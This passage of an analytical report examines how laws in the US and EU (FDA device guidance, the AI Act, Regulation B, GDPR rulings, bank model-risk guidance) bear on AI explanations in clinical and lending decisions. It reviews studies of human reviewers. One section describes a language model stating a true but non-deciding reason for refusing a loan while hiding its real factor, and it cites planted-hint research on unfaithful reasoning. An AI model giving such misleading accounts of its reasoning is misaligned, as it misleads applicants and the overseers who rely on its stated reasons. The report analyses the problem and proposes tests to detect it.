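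In the case of the woman with the missed clot, this last recommendation calls for a note that the software hadn't searched older letters. The agency also advises putting the information most important to the decision first and keeping further detail available, to avoid overloading the reader.

The guidance limits how much a maker can leave unexplained, though it doesn't rule out opaque or proprietary models. One of its examples is software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram, using the patient's record and the radiologist's written findings. The maker trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites and clearly describes its purpose and users. The FDA still classes it as a device because the radiologist or doctor can't tell which information the software used, has no details of how the cases were distributed or whether the validation data were independent, and sees recommendations without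 the key variables that influenced them.

Citations don't necessarily solve the problem. Another example is software that ranks depression treatments using a database of clinical studies. It discloses which patient information it considers, but it fails because the doctor can't open the full reports and the software doesn't identify the studies that best match her patient. Requiring it to identify those studies is sensible given Chanda and colleagues' results with CORA. A doctor who can see how closely a study matches her patient has at least some means of discounting it.

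In an example that passes, software lists treatments for kidney failure and shows how the patient's details match the guideline's criteria and whether any expected information was missing.

### When there is no time to review

Even an excellent record may not help when a decision is urgent. The FDA doesn't consider software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to meet the fourth criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis. It adds that time pressure makes automation bias worse. The earlier guidance dealt with urgency under the third criterion, but the January version moved most of that discussion to the fourth, according to National Law Review. Urgency fits better there because it makes a suggestion harder to check without turning it into an order.

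In one of the agency's examples, software estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The agency doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against this software, but it would regulate the same software if it predicted an event in the next 24 hours. An alarm for sepsis or stroke is also a device.

The software that calculated the woman's Wells score uses ordinary facts from her chart, and its reasoning is easy to follow. But an untreated embolism can kill quickly, and checking the reasoning takes time, because someone has to find the 2019 letter or ask about it. So the FDA might well class the software as a device, even though it shows every stage of its reasoning.

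The fourth criterion concerns what the software is for and what it makes possible, but it doesn't require the maker to measure whether clinicians resist incorrect advice. The FDA mentions only that some developers may need usability testing. Software could meet the criterion even if its users repeat wrong diagnoses as often as the radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' study did.

### Information about the product

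Hospitals often get predictive tools as part of their electronic record system, which brings in a second set of federal rules. The health department's technology office (ASTP/ONC) runs a certification program for these systems. Certification is voluntary, but more than 96% of hospitals use certified products, according to National Law Review.

Under the program, developers who supply a predictive tool with a certified system must provide detailed "source attributes", as Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) explains. These form a label, or "model card", that describes the tool's purpose, the data used to develop it and its performance in validation, among other things.

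A proposed rule called HTI-5 would remove the model card requirements completely, according to ASTP/ONC's page for the rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. The office's reasons include a lack of demonstrated clinical utility, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*. HTI-5 was still a proposal in late August 2026, so it had not changed what developers have to supply.

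The office has a point about usefulness at the bedside. Knowing an AI's overall accuracy hardly helped Behzad and colleagues' participants, and a model card can't show that the software skipped a letter in one patient's file. But a hospital choosing between two products needs to know which patients the makers tested them on, and a staged record can't provide that because it describes one decision at a time.

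### Three articles of the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include stand-alone systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as assessing a person's creditworthiness, and AI in products that already need safety checks under other EU laws, such as many medical devices.

Article 13 requires the provider to make the system transparent enough for the organisation using it, which the Act calls the deployer, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and, where relevant, the information needed to explain its output. A bank or hospital could have all this without any individual decision being easy to follow.

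Under Article 14, the people who oversee the system while it is running must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Awareness is a modest standard, though, since clinicians in Choudhury and colleagues' study accepted wrong recommendations even when given immediate feedback.

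Neither article applies to these systems yet. The AI Omnibus, an amending regulation that came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed both. For stand-alone systems, including those for credit assessment, the start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as National Law Review reports. For AI in regulated products, it is now 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high-risk AI system rules* (2026).

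Article 86 gives a person the right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision about her on the output of an Annex III system. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making* reproduces the wording, which entitles her to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

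For a refused loan, the first might be that a score below a set level triggered an automatic refusal, and the second that the score was low because of missed payments. The applicant isn't entitled to the whole computation. Article 86(3) also limits the right to cases where other EU law doesn't already provide it, so a person with an equivalent right under data protection law would use that instead.

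Article 86 gives most patients no right to an explanation. It covers only the high-risk systems listed in Annex III. That list includes systems for triaging emergency patients, but software that diagnoses pneumonia from an X-ray normally counts as high-risk because it is a medical device, which is a separate category. A borrower could therefore have a right to an explanation under Article 86 that a misdiagnosed patient lacks. The likely justification is that the patient's doctor can question the software for her, but this helps her only if the doctor does so.

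It's also unclear when Article 86 starts to apply. Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) notes that the Omnibus left the Act's general application date unchanged, apart from provisions with their own dates. The Omnibus postponed most of the high-risk obligations in Chapter III, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, but the European Commission's *Article 86* page places the right to an explanation in Chapter IX. On a literal reading, the right has therefore applied since 2 August 2026. A lender could reply that a right that depends on a system being "high-risk" can't apply until the rules on high-risk systems do. The literal reading seems slightly stronger to me, but a cautious lender would prepare for requests now. The Austrian Ministry of Social Affairs has already commissioned guidance on how to answer them, the *Enlightenment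 4.0 Business Manual* (2025).

### The reasons for refusing a loan

For decades, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required American lenders that refuse credit to give the applicant an adverse action notice with their specific reasons, or tell her that she can ask for them. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the statement of reasons to "be specific and indicate the principal reason(s)", as quoted in WBK's *CFPB Issues Circular Explaining the Adverse Action Notification Requirements*. It isn't enough for a lender to say that the applicant did not meet its internal standards or that her score was too low.

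Under the official commentary on Regulation B, the lender's reasons must accurately describe the factors it considered or scored, and it can't leave out a principal one. It doesn't have to explain why a factor counts. If a car's age led the lender to refuse a car loan, the lender must disclose that, even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with her reliability. In the terms Barez and colleagues use, the law requires the stated reasons to have caused the decision, but it doesn't require them to be sound.

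For a score made up of points, the commentary offers a way to find the principal reasons. The lender compares the applicant with people who scored at or just above the pass mark. For each factor $j$,

$$\text{gap}_j = \bar{s}_j - s_j$$

where $s_j$ is the applicant's points and $\bar{s}_j$ is the average for those who just passed. The factors with the largest gaps are the reasons to disclose. Suppose people who just passed averaged 40 points for repayment history and 25 for time in their job, and the applicant got 30 and 5. Her gaps are 10 and 20, so her time in the job is the stronger reason, even though repayment history carries more points. The commentary also allows comparison with the average of all applicants, which could produce a different order.

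The rule also covers decisions made in stages. If an applicant fails an initial score, the reasons given for the refusal must come from the factors in that score. If she passes but a loan officer then refuses her, the reasons must come from what the officer reviewed. If the score is inconclusive and the officer refuses her after a further assessment, the reasons must come from both stages. A lender can follow this rule easily if it keeps a separate record for each stage, but one that uses a single model for everything has to work out afterwards which factors mattered.

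### The withdrawn circulars

Many newer models have no points to subtract. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, concluded in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that a lender using such a model must still give specific reasons, even if the algorithm is too complex for the lender to identify them.

A second circular, CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2024), covered the sample forms in Regulation B, which contain a checklist of common reasons. The Bureau held that a lender couldn't tick the closest item if it wasn't the true reason. If an algorithm had scored an applicant lower because of her profession, the lender probably couldn't give "insufficient projected income" as the reason.

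Neither circular is in effect. The CFPB withdrew both on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. WBK reported that the Bureau said then that it might reissue some of them.

The Act and Regulation B remain in force because the circulars the Bureau withdrew only interpreted them. Neither contains an exception for complicated models. Lenders may face a lower risk of federal enforcement, and they have lost some useful examples of what counts as a specific reason. But applicants can also sue under the Act, and claiming that a model is too complex to give reasons would be as weak a defence as before.

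### Two European rulings on credit scores

In Europe, much of the law on explaining credit decisions comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Where the GDPR permits such decisions, Article 15(1)(h) entitles the person to meaningful information about the logic involved.

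SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated a score for how likely a woman was to repay a loan, and a bank refused to lend to her. When she asked how SCHUFA had reached the score, it gave her only general information and withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that it merely supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. The EU Court of Justice rejected this argument in December 2023, in case C-634/21. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could be left without an explanation, because the bank would be unable to explain the score and the agency would have no duty to.

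The SCHUFA ruling matters to anyone who divides a decision into stages, because the legal decision may occur before the last stage. If a loan officer nearly always follows the score, her signature doesn't make an automated decision a human one. A staged record could show how often she departs from the score, which might help or hurt the lender's case. The same reasoning might extend to a clinic where staff always follow a triage score, but SCHUFA was about credit, and courts don't have to apply it that broadly.

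In the second case, C-203/22, a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. In February 2025 the Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that Dun & Bradstreet had applied to her data to reach the result. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this requirement, because she couldn't be expected to understand them. It might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result.

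If the company considers some of this information a trade secret, it has to give that information to the court or data protection authority, which weighs the two sides' interests.

This is a reason not to send an applicant the full log of a staged decision. The log might suit an auditor, but for the applicant it could be the kind of step-by-step description that the Court found inadequate. A statement like "with two fewer missed payments, you would have passed" is shorter and more useful, provided the lender has checked that it's true.

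### What banks have to understand about their own models

Banking supervisors focus on a different reader, the bank itself. For 15 years, American banks followed SR 11-7, guidance on the risk of relying on faulty models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced it on 17 April 2026. The other two federal bank regulators issued the same text, and the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models.

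The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It describes "effective challenge", in which independent experts with enough standing to force changes examine a model critically. They look at its design, compare its predictions with what happened, and keep monitoring it. The guidance mentions interpretability measures only as one option when it isn't practical to evaluate the theory behind a model. Another is to compare the model with others. A bank could therefore approve an opaque model based on its performance.

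The guidance sets no enforceable standards. The Federal Reserve won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although a bank can still face action for unsafe practices or for breaking the law. A footnote excludes generative AI, which includes language models, and agentic AI, meaning systems that act with some independence. The definition of a model also leaves out simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical or economic theory behind them.

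With these exclusions, the guidance may cover only part of a staged system. Suppose a language model extracts income from an applicant's documents, a formula divides her debts by that income, and a statistical model estimates her risk of default. Only the last component clearly falls within the guidance, yet a mistake by the first would make all the later results unreliable. The guidance does recommend checking the quality of a model's inputs, and it leaves banks to decide on controls for tools it doesn't cover.

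In November the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), which supervises national banks, published a framework to help its examiners assess generative and agentic AI, including in credit decisions. Examiners can consider how serious and reversible a decision is, how independently the system acts, and whether anyone can explain or trace its outputs, according to Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026). National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* adds that they may look for records detailed enough to reconstruct the AI's significant actions. A staged record would suit that purpose well, but the framework creates no new requirements.

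### What a staged record would satisfy

The table assumes a record that lists each stage's inputs and outputs, the source of each entry and anything missing. The last two columns are an interpretation of the rules, because no court or agency has ruled on such a record.

| Rule | Status | Who has to understand | What the record would supply | What it would not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US device exclusion, fourth criterion | In force; FDA guidance is non-binding | Health professional | The patient's details, missing data and how they led to the recommendation | Validation results, or time to review an urgent decision |
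| US source attributes for predictive tools | In force; removal proposed | Users of certified record systems | Very little | The tool's purpose, development data and general performance |
| AI Act, Article 13 | December 2027 for credit scoring, August 2028 for regulated products | Organisation using the system | Help in interpreting an output | Instructions, accuracy and known risks |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Same dates | Person overseeing the system | Points at which to check and correct it | The authority to override it, and protection from automation bias |
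| AI Act, Article 86 | Start date unclear | Person affected | The AI's role at each stage and the main elements | An explanation in plain language |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | In force; circulars withdrawn | Applicant | The stage she failed and the factors it used | Proof that the stated reasons caused the refusal |
| GDPR, Article 22 (SCHUFA) | In force | Person scored, and a court if she sues | How closely the final decision followed the score | A legal basis for automating the decision, or a way to contest it |
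| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) (Dun & Bradstreet Austria) | In force | Person scored | The data used at each stage | A short account of the logic; the full log is too long |
| US model risk guidance | Current, but not enforceable | Bank's own experts | Documentation of the statistical stages | Independent challenge and comparison with outcomes |
| OCC framework | Current, but with no new requirements | Bank examiners | A trail for reconstructing the AI's actions | Testing, and limits on what the AI can do |

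The reasoning record is most useful for meeting these rules when the reader is a professional who can follow it up, and least useful when the rule concerns the product as a whole. It is good raw material for an explanation to the applicant, but someone still has to find out which entries affected the decision and explain them briefly.

### A readable reason can be the wrong one

An adverse action notice written by a language model can explain a refusal in clear, specific sentences and still omit the deciding factor. Suppose the model assesses an application, recommends refusal and writes: "Your monthly debts are too high for your income." The applicant's debts are high, but the deciding factor was the name of her employer, which the model associated with unstable work.

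A compliance officer who compares the stated reason with the file will find nothing wrong, because the statement is true and many lenders would consider it a good reason to refuse. But it isn't the reason for this refusal, so the notice violates Regulation B. The applicant might spend a year paying off her debts and then be refused again. If her employer served as a proxy for race or sex in the model, she couldn't tell from the notice.

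The same text would do less harm in medicine, where a doctor can check it against the patient. A chain of thought can therefore nearly satisfy the FDA's fourth criterion but fall well short of what the law requires of a lender. Still, the FDA's mammogram example refers to the variables that "influenced" a recommendation, and a chain of thought can get those wrong too, as Afolabi and colleagues showed with planted hints.

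If the stated reason for refusing a loan is the applicant's debts, the lender can test it by lowering the debts in the file and running the model again, several times if its answers vary. If the application is still refused, the debts alone probably didn't cause the refusal. A lender could also use this test to produce the kind of explanation that the Court of Justice suggested in the Dun & Bradstreet case.

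But changing one factor at a time can miss a real reason. If high debts and a recent missed payment were each enough for a refusal, removing only one would not change the decision, and the test would wrongly suggest that neither was a reason. The lender therefore also has to change them together. Ten yes-or-no factors have $2^{10}$, or 1,024, combinations, which a computer can easily test, but a free-text file has no complete list of factors to try.

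A strict handover makes the list short, but it moves the problem to the first component. Suppose an applicant has held the same job for nine years, and the first component writes "employment: unstable" because of the employer's name. Tests of the second component will correctly identify unstable employment as the reason for refusal. It is doubtful that the notice may give only that reason, because the commentary requires lenders to describe accurately the factors they considered, and the applicant would want to know why the job was labelled unstable.

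## Applying the method to lending and investment decisions

Besides the sore throat case, Sanwal gives a financial example of layered chain of thought. A user asks whether to invest $10,000 in Company X, which claims rapid growth in solar panels. With an ordinary chain of thought, the model cites rising demand, describes the company as well positioned, and recommends investing if the user has money to spare. In the layered version, the system checks a financial database and finds that the company's patent is still pending. It then takes into account the established competitors and the user's tolerance for risk, and suggests a moderate or cautious investment until the patent is granted.

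The example illustrates how a lookup can reveal something missing from a fluent argument. It does not test the method, because the company is hypothetical and there is no actual outcome to compare the two answers with.

It also leaves out the hardest part of the question, which is whether the shares are worth their price. Neither answer mentions the price. A company with a pending patent can be a good investment if its shares are cheap enough. If other investors already know about the patent, the price probably reflects it. Checking a database can confirm the patent's status but not whether the shares are fairly priced.

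### A loan refused over the wrong income

Loans suit the method better, because much of the decision consists of documents, sums and the lender's own written rules. Take an invented applicant who earns $5,000 a month before tax, takes home $4,000, and pays $2,000 a month on her debts. Suppose the lender refuses anyone whose debt payments exceed 43% of gross income. The software reads her payslip, which shows both income figures, and may pick the wrong one:

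| Stage | Reads gross pay | Reads take-home pay |
|---|---|---|
| Verified income | $5,000 | $4,000 |
| Existing debts | $2,000 a month | $2,000 a month |
| Debt-to-income ratio | 40% | 50% |
| Policy rule (limit 43%) | Within the limit | Over the limit |
| Stated reason | None needed | "Debts too high for income" |

As with the missed clot, everything below the first row is correct given the first row, so redoing the division won't catch the mistake.

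Testing whether the stated reason caused the refusal doesn't help either. If the lender lowers her payments to $1,700 and reruns the model, the ratio falls to 42.5% and the model approves her, so the stated reason did cause the refusal. It is still false, because her real ratio is 40%. The applicant whose employer's name counted against her was given a reason that was true of her but hadn't decided the outcome. A lender therefore needs to test both whether a reason is true and whether it decided the outcome.

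Comparing the income entry with the payslip can catch this mistake, but a program that only searches the payslip for "4,000" will find it and pass the entry. The program has to read the label beside the figure or compare the entry with a second source. For example, if the application form gives her salary as $60,000 a year, that is $5,000 a month, which conflicts with the $4,000 entry.

A lender can also work out which files need a second look. If take-home pay is about 80% of gross, using it in place of gross multiplies the applicant's ratio by 1.25. This wrongly refuses only applicants whose true ratio is above 34.4% and up to 43%, and their recorded ratios will be between 43% and about 54%. An applicant recorded at 70% would have been refused anyway, because the true ratio is about 56%. Applicants won't complain about mistakes in their favour, such as a missed car loan, so the lender needs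 a similar check on files just below the limit.

The applicant could also check the decision, since she knows what she earns. She may well believe a notice that gives only one reason, that her debts are too high. If the notice also lists "monthly income used: $4,000", she can see what went wrong, much as the woman with the clot could contradict "no previous clot". But the woman could do that before her test, while the applicant gets the notice after she has been refused.

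### What language models do with financial text

*Credit Cards, Confusion, Computation, and Consequences* (2026) supports using a program for the arithmetic instead of the model. It presents CreditQA, a set of numerical questions about real credit card agreements, which contain many conditions and exceptions. Models were more accurate with methods such as program-of-thought prompting, where the model writes a short program and a computer runs it.

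Many errors remained, however, concentrated in questions about fees, penalties and restrictions. According to the paper, these terms burden financially vulnerable customers most. A program can correctly calculate a late fee from the wrong clause, just as Yao and colleagues' lookup could return the right scan for the wrong topic.

Step-by-step reasoning doesn't reliably help with financial language, either. *Reasoning or Overthinking* (2025) compared models' judgements of the sentiment of short financial news excerpts with those of human annotators. Models did better when they gave a judgement first and explained it afterwards than when they reasoned first. The o3-mini model, which OpenAI optimised for reasoning, showed signs of overthinking. That model is now old, and the task depends more on a quick impression than on analysis, so the results might differ for loan decisions. Still, most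 of the models that Wu and colleagues tested on clinical text also got worse when they reasoned first.

This creates an awkward choice for a lender, because the format that worked better on this task produces only a post hoc explanation.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) lists financial decisions among those where unfaithful reasoning could mislead people, but it does not measure how faithful models' financial reasoning is. The medical experiments with planted hints and edited questions seem to have no financial counterpart yet, though one would be easy to build. For example, a lender could plant a colleague's remark, such as "seemed unreliable on the phone", in a hundred old loan files.

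### Lay people with a loan algorithm

The experiments on human review of loan algorithms mostly predate language models, but they address the same problem. In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen (2019) recruited 732 people online to judge real loans that the company Lending Club issued in 2015. Each participant read profiles of 40 borrowers, which gave seven facts including income, credit score and interest rate, and estimated the chance that each borrower would default, in steps of 10%. An algorithm had made its own estimates from the same facts.

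Each estimate earned a score of

$$1 - (\text{estimated risk} - \text{outcome})^2$$

where the outcome is 1 for a default and 0 for a repaid loan. An estimate of 20% therefore scores 0.96 if the borrower repays and 0.36 if he defaults. Green and Chen give these averages:

| What participants saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| Profile only | 0.757 |
| Algorithm's estimate, with the real outcome after each case | 0.779 |
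| Algorithm's estimate | 0.802 |
| Algorithm's estimate, after giving their own | 0.813 |
| *Algorithm alone* | *0.823* |

Another group saw the algorithm's estimate and a list of the features that had raised or lowered it. Their accuracy didn't differ significantly from that of people who saw only the estimate. But among the five groups helped by the algorithm, only this one relied on the algorithm more when its estimates were better (p = 0.006), as good oversight requires.

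That result is interesting but fragile. Green and Chen ran the same test on five displays, both in this setting and for predictions about defendants awaiting trial. With ten tests, the chance of at least one result this strong by luck is about 6%. For the pretrial predictions, people who saw explanations relied on the algorithm *less* when it was better.

Participants did best when they gave their own estimate before seeing the algorithm's, though probably not for the reason usually given. Their first estimates already averaged 0.799, compared with 0.757 for people who never saw the algorithm, and this difference accounts for about three-quarters of their advantage. Green and Chen think these participants had learned from seeing the algorithm's estimates for earlier cases. If so, learning to imitate the algorithm may have mattered more than protecting their independent judgement.

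Feedback backfired. After seeing the first outcome, which could only be default or no default, participants started to predict in the same all-or-nothing way and gave estimates of 0% risk 2.8 times as often as before. In lending, one outcome is a poor basis for judging a risk estimate, because 20% can be a good estimate for someone who goes on to default.

Every group that had the algorithm's help did worse than the algorithm alone. This isn't surprising, since the participants had no expertise and no facts that the algorithm lacked. The comparison is weak evidence about a loan officer who has met the borrower, but it may apply to one who sees only what is on the screen.

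Seeing a risk score can change how people act on a risk as well as how they estimate it. *Unexpected Consequences of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, a NeurIPS abstract for a talk on Chen's work with Green, reports that participants who saw risk scores became more averse to risk. Green and Chen (2020) warn in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* that such a change could shift public policy without democratic debate. In lending, it could lead a bank to refuse more applicants even though their risk hasn't changed.

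### Loan officers who had something to add

Results from field experiments are more hopeful. In *1 + 1 > 2?*, Lu and Zhang (2025) worked with a large Asian microloan company and varied how much information its evaluators had and whether they saw explanations of the algorithm's output. Neither more information nor explanations alone helped the evaluators improve on the algorithm. With both, they achieved a lower default rate than the algorithm did alone, and gender gaps also shrank. Lu and Zhang conclude that the evaluators corrected some of the algorithm's mistakes by connecting new details about the borrower with others they had overlooked.

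A lower default rate can be a misleading measure, since a lender can always get one by refusing more people. But the pattern makes sense, because an explanation tells the evaluator what the algorithm considered, and she needs other evidence to see what it missed. There is some support for this in radiology, where *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) found that information about the patient's context improved radiologists' performance, while AI predictions on average did not.

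Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025), in *The Power of Disagreement*, used a similar design, giving evaluators limited or rich information, with or without the algorithm's rationale. Evaluators and the algorithm together did better than either did alone. Evaluators made better decisions when they noticed that the algorithm contradicted itself. In a hypothetical case, it might recommend refusing an applicant because of a steady job and a clean repayment record. Simply thinking differently from the algorithm led evaluators to disagree with it more, but didn't improve their decisions.

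In an interview for ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Lu said that seeing the rationale helped evaluators choose better when to disagree, but didn't make them disagree much more often. They refused fewer good borrowers without approving significantly more bad ones, though too much disagreement made decisions worse.

Of the finance studies, this one comes closest to showing that displayed reasoning helps a reviewer catch errors. But Lu and Zhang worked on both experiments, so the second isn't independent confirmation of the first. It's also doubtful that the benefit would carry over to language models. An algorithm that lists its most influential factors can expose a mismatch, whereas a language model asked to justify refusing a loan will usually write something coherent even when the decision is wrong, as GPT-4V did when it misdiagnosed moles. iStart's *AI explanations may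 do more harm than good* describes research in which narrative explanations discouraged people from correctly overriding flawed AI recommendations. That research involved screening innovations, so it is only weak evidence of what might happen with loans.

Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, studied when human judgement adds anything to a credit model. Their 428 lenders were companies that let business customers pay later, and all of them used scores and credit limits from the same platform. Chance gave half of the lenders a slider for adjusting the model's recommendations. (Costello sits on the platform's advisory board.)

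Lenders with the slider ended up with better portfolios overall, but credit risk improved only for very opaque customers, meaning private firms with neither public accounts nor a social media presence. Human adjustment made no detectable difference for other customers. The lenders presumably had information about the opaque firms that was unavailable to the model.

In much consumer lending, a loan officer who sees only the application, the credit report and the algorithm's score can check whether the software copied the file correctly, but she has no equivalent of a patient to examine. She might phone the applicant or the applicant's employer, and some lenders arrange this kind of contact. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studies a financial technology company where people make the final decision on small business loans after seeing the AI's recommendation.

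### When the reviewer would rather not know

A lender and a borrower can want different things, while a doctor and patient usually both want the correct diagnosis. This difference affects whether anyone reads an AI's reasons. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Alex Chan of Harvard Business School had participants act as loan officers for real $10,000 loans. According to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, they had to choose between two unemployed borrowers, one rated low risk by an AI and the other high risk. About 80% chose to see the risk ratings, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation.

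When explanations showed that the AI had penalised women or people who weren't white, participants were more likely to override it. But participants whose bonuses depended on repayment were keener to see the predictions and more likely to avoid the explanations. In a version that drew attention to auditing for fairness, they skipped the explanation about 10 percentage points more often than people with neutral pay. The gap almost vanished when arbitrary details replaced the demographic ones, so they weren't avoiding the explanations only to save time reading.

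A second experiment had no conflict over fairness, and participants still undervalued explanations. The AI had rated a loan as high risk, perhaps because of a two-year gap in employment. Participants learned that the borrower had spent those years earning a professional certificate. This made an explanation more useful, because if it showed that the gap was behind the rating, they would have a good reason to discount the rating. But the amount they were willing to pay for the explanation fell by 25.6%. It rose, by 23.7%, only after someone had explained this reasoning to them.

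A design that shows the reasoning only on request would therefore be riskier in lending than in medicine. A lender might have to require reviewers to open the entries that could change a decision, and a bonus based on repayment could undermine even that requirement.

The conflict can also favor approval. When lenders in Costello and colleagues' study faced strong competition for a customer, those with the slider took on worse credit risks but gained more future sales. That may have been good business, but a reviewer who stands to win sales may accept a weak application for reasons unrelated to the file.

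*My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025) reports a field experiment on investment advice at a large European savings bank. Customers received advice either from an AI alone or from an AI with a human banker who had the final say. The banker's involvement didn't make the advice worse, but it didn't make it clearly better either. Customers still followed it more often than advice from the AI alone, especially for riskier decisions, and were better off as a result. If the AI had been recommending the bank's most expensive fund, following the advice more often would have cost them money.

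### Which parts carry over

| Part of the method | Does it carry over? | Evidence or reason |
|---|---|---|
| Redoing calculations | Yes | The formula is the same for every applicant, and running code improved accuracy on credit card agreements |
| Comparing entries with documents | Yes | Payslips and statements exist outside the model, but the check must match labels as well as numbers |
| Applying written policy | Mostly | Lenders write their own limits; models still misread long agreements |
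| Editing a file to test faithfulness | The test does, but not the medical results | Loan files have more fixed fields, but the models and tasks differ |
| Having the reviewer confirm entries | Plausible | A loan officer can compare a payslip with an entry; nobody has tested this |
| Having the reviewer answer first | Hypothesis | It worked best for Green and Chen's lay participants |
| Showing reasoning so that reviewers reject wrong advice | Hypothesis | Wang and colleagues found better-timed disagreement, but not with a language model's reasoning |
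| Judging whether an investment is worth its price | No | No record or formula settles it |

The first three rows concern the software and carry over to finance, since a wrong sum is wrong in any field. The findings about clinicians may not, because they depend on what the reviewer knows. The radiologists could look for a tumour on the scan, whatever the model wrote about it, but a loan officer has to decide before anyone knows whether the borrower will default.

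### Repayments that nobody observes

When a lender refuses an applicant, nobody learns whether she would have repaid. In medicine, a patient with a missed clot may come back, and a later scan can show who was right. Green and Chen's experiment left out refused applicants, since their data covered only loans that Lending Club had granted.

The gap makes adoption of correct advice and resistance to incorrect advice impossible to measure from a lender's ordinary records. These are the cases where the officer's first answer differs from the AI's advice:

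| Applicant would | Officer's first answer | AI's advice | If the officer keeps her answer | If she switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repay | Approve | Refuse | Lender sees repayment | Lender sees nothing |
| Repay | Refuse | Approve | Lender sees nothing | Lender sees repayment |
| Default | Approve | Refuse | Lender sees default | Lender sees nothing |
| Default | Refuse | Approve | Lender sees nothing | Lender sees default |

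In the first row the AI is wrong, and the only cases with a visible outcome are those where the officer resisted it, so her resistance will look perfect even if she gave in nine times out of ten. In the last row the AI is also wrong, but the only visible cases are those where she gave in, so her resistance will look like zero. The combined resistance rate for the two rows mostly reflects how many cases of each kind resulted in a loan.

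A lender can fill the gap by granting a random sample of the loans it would normally refuse. This costs money and can harm people who borrow more than they can repay. Lu's claim that evaluators refused fewer good borrowers requires such repayment data or an estimate in its place.

Errors of fact are much easier to handle. A reviewer can establish that $4,000 isn't the applicant's gross income, and that the lender's policy would have approved her at $5,000, without waiting to see whether she repays a loan.

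### Applicants who respond to the reasons

An applicant who learns that her debt-to-income ratio was too high may be able to lower it without becoming a safer borrower, whereas a patient who learns why the software suspects pneumonia can do little to change her X-ray. If an applicant earns $5,000 a month and pays $2,250 toward debts, her ratio is 45%. One of those debts might be a car loan with $10,800 left to pay over three years, or $300 a month ignoring interest. Spreading the loan over five years cuts the payment to $180 and her ratio to 42.6%, which is within the limit. She still owes the same amount, and with interest she will pay more in total.

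This gives lenders a motive to keep their reasons vague, though the law on refusals limits how vague they can be. Disclosing a rule does less damage if the rule is based on something applicants can't easily change without reducing their risk. For example, total debt would be harder to rearrange than monthly payments, though it may predict default less well.

The applicant is also owed an explanation, though a shorter one than the reviewer needs. The EU Court of Justice suggested telling her what would have changed the result, such as "you would have passed with payments of $2,150", but *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms* (2021) found that such explanations weren't popular with users, though academics favor them. People may still find them useful, since the explanations they prefer aren't necessarily the ones that help them spot a mistake.

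### Thousands of files a day

Large consumer lenders can receive far more applications than a clinic has patients. If a lender handles 2,000 applications a day and an officer takes one minute to confirm each of two entries per application, the checks take about 67 hours a day. If only a tenth of the applications are close enough to the limit for a likely mistake to matter, checking just those takes less than seven hours.

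Besides lowering cost, such a reduction could help loan officers check entries more carefully. In a study of small business lending, Liu (2020) found that a machine learning model used the recorded facts about a borrower much better than loan officers did. The officers' main weaknesses were limited attention and overreaction to striking accounting figures. Like doctors, they would probably click through a long list of entries without checking each one.

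Lenders can at least detect more easily than hospitals can when staff confirm entries without checking them. *Attention Constraints and Financial Inclusion* used timestamps on about 146,000 retail loan applications at a large Chinese bank to measure how long officers spent reviewing each one. If a lender's staff typically confirm an income entry in two seconds, they aren't opening the payslip.

### What banks already know how to do

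One could argue that medicine has more to learn from banking than the reverse. Banks have validated their models for decades and have repayment data on very large numbers of loans, while hospitals often don't find out whether a diagnosis was right.

For the model itself, the argument is a good one. Suppose the software reads take-home pay instead of gross on 1% of files. If a validation team compares the income entry with the payslip on 300 random files, the chance that it will find at least one such mistake is

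$$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 95\%$$

and it can then look for others of the same kind. Few hospitals have anything this systematic for their decision support.

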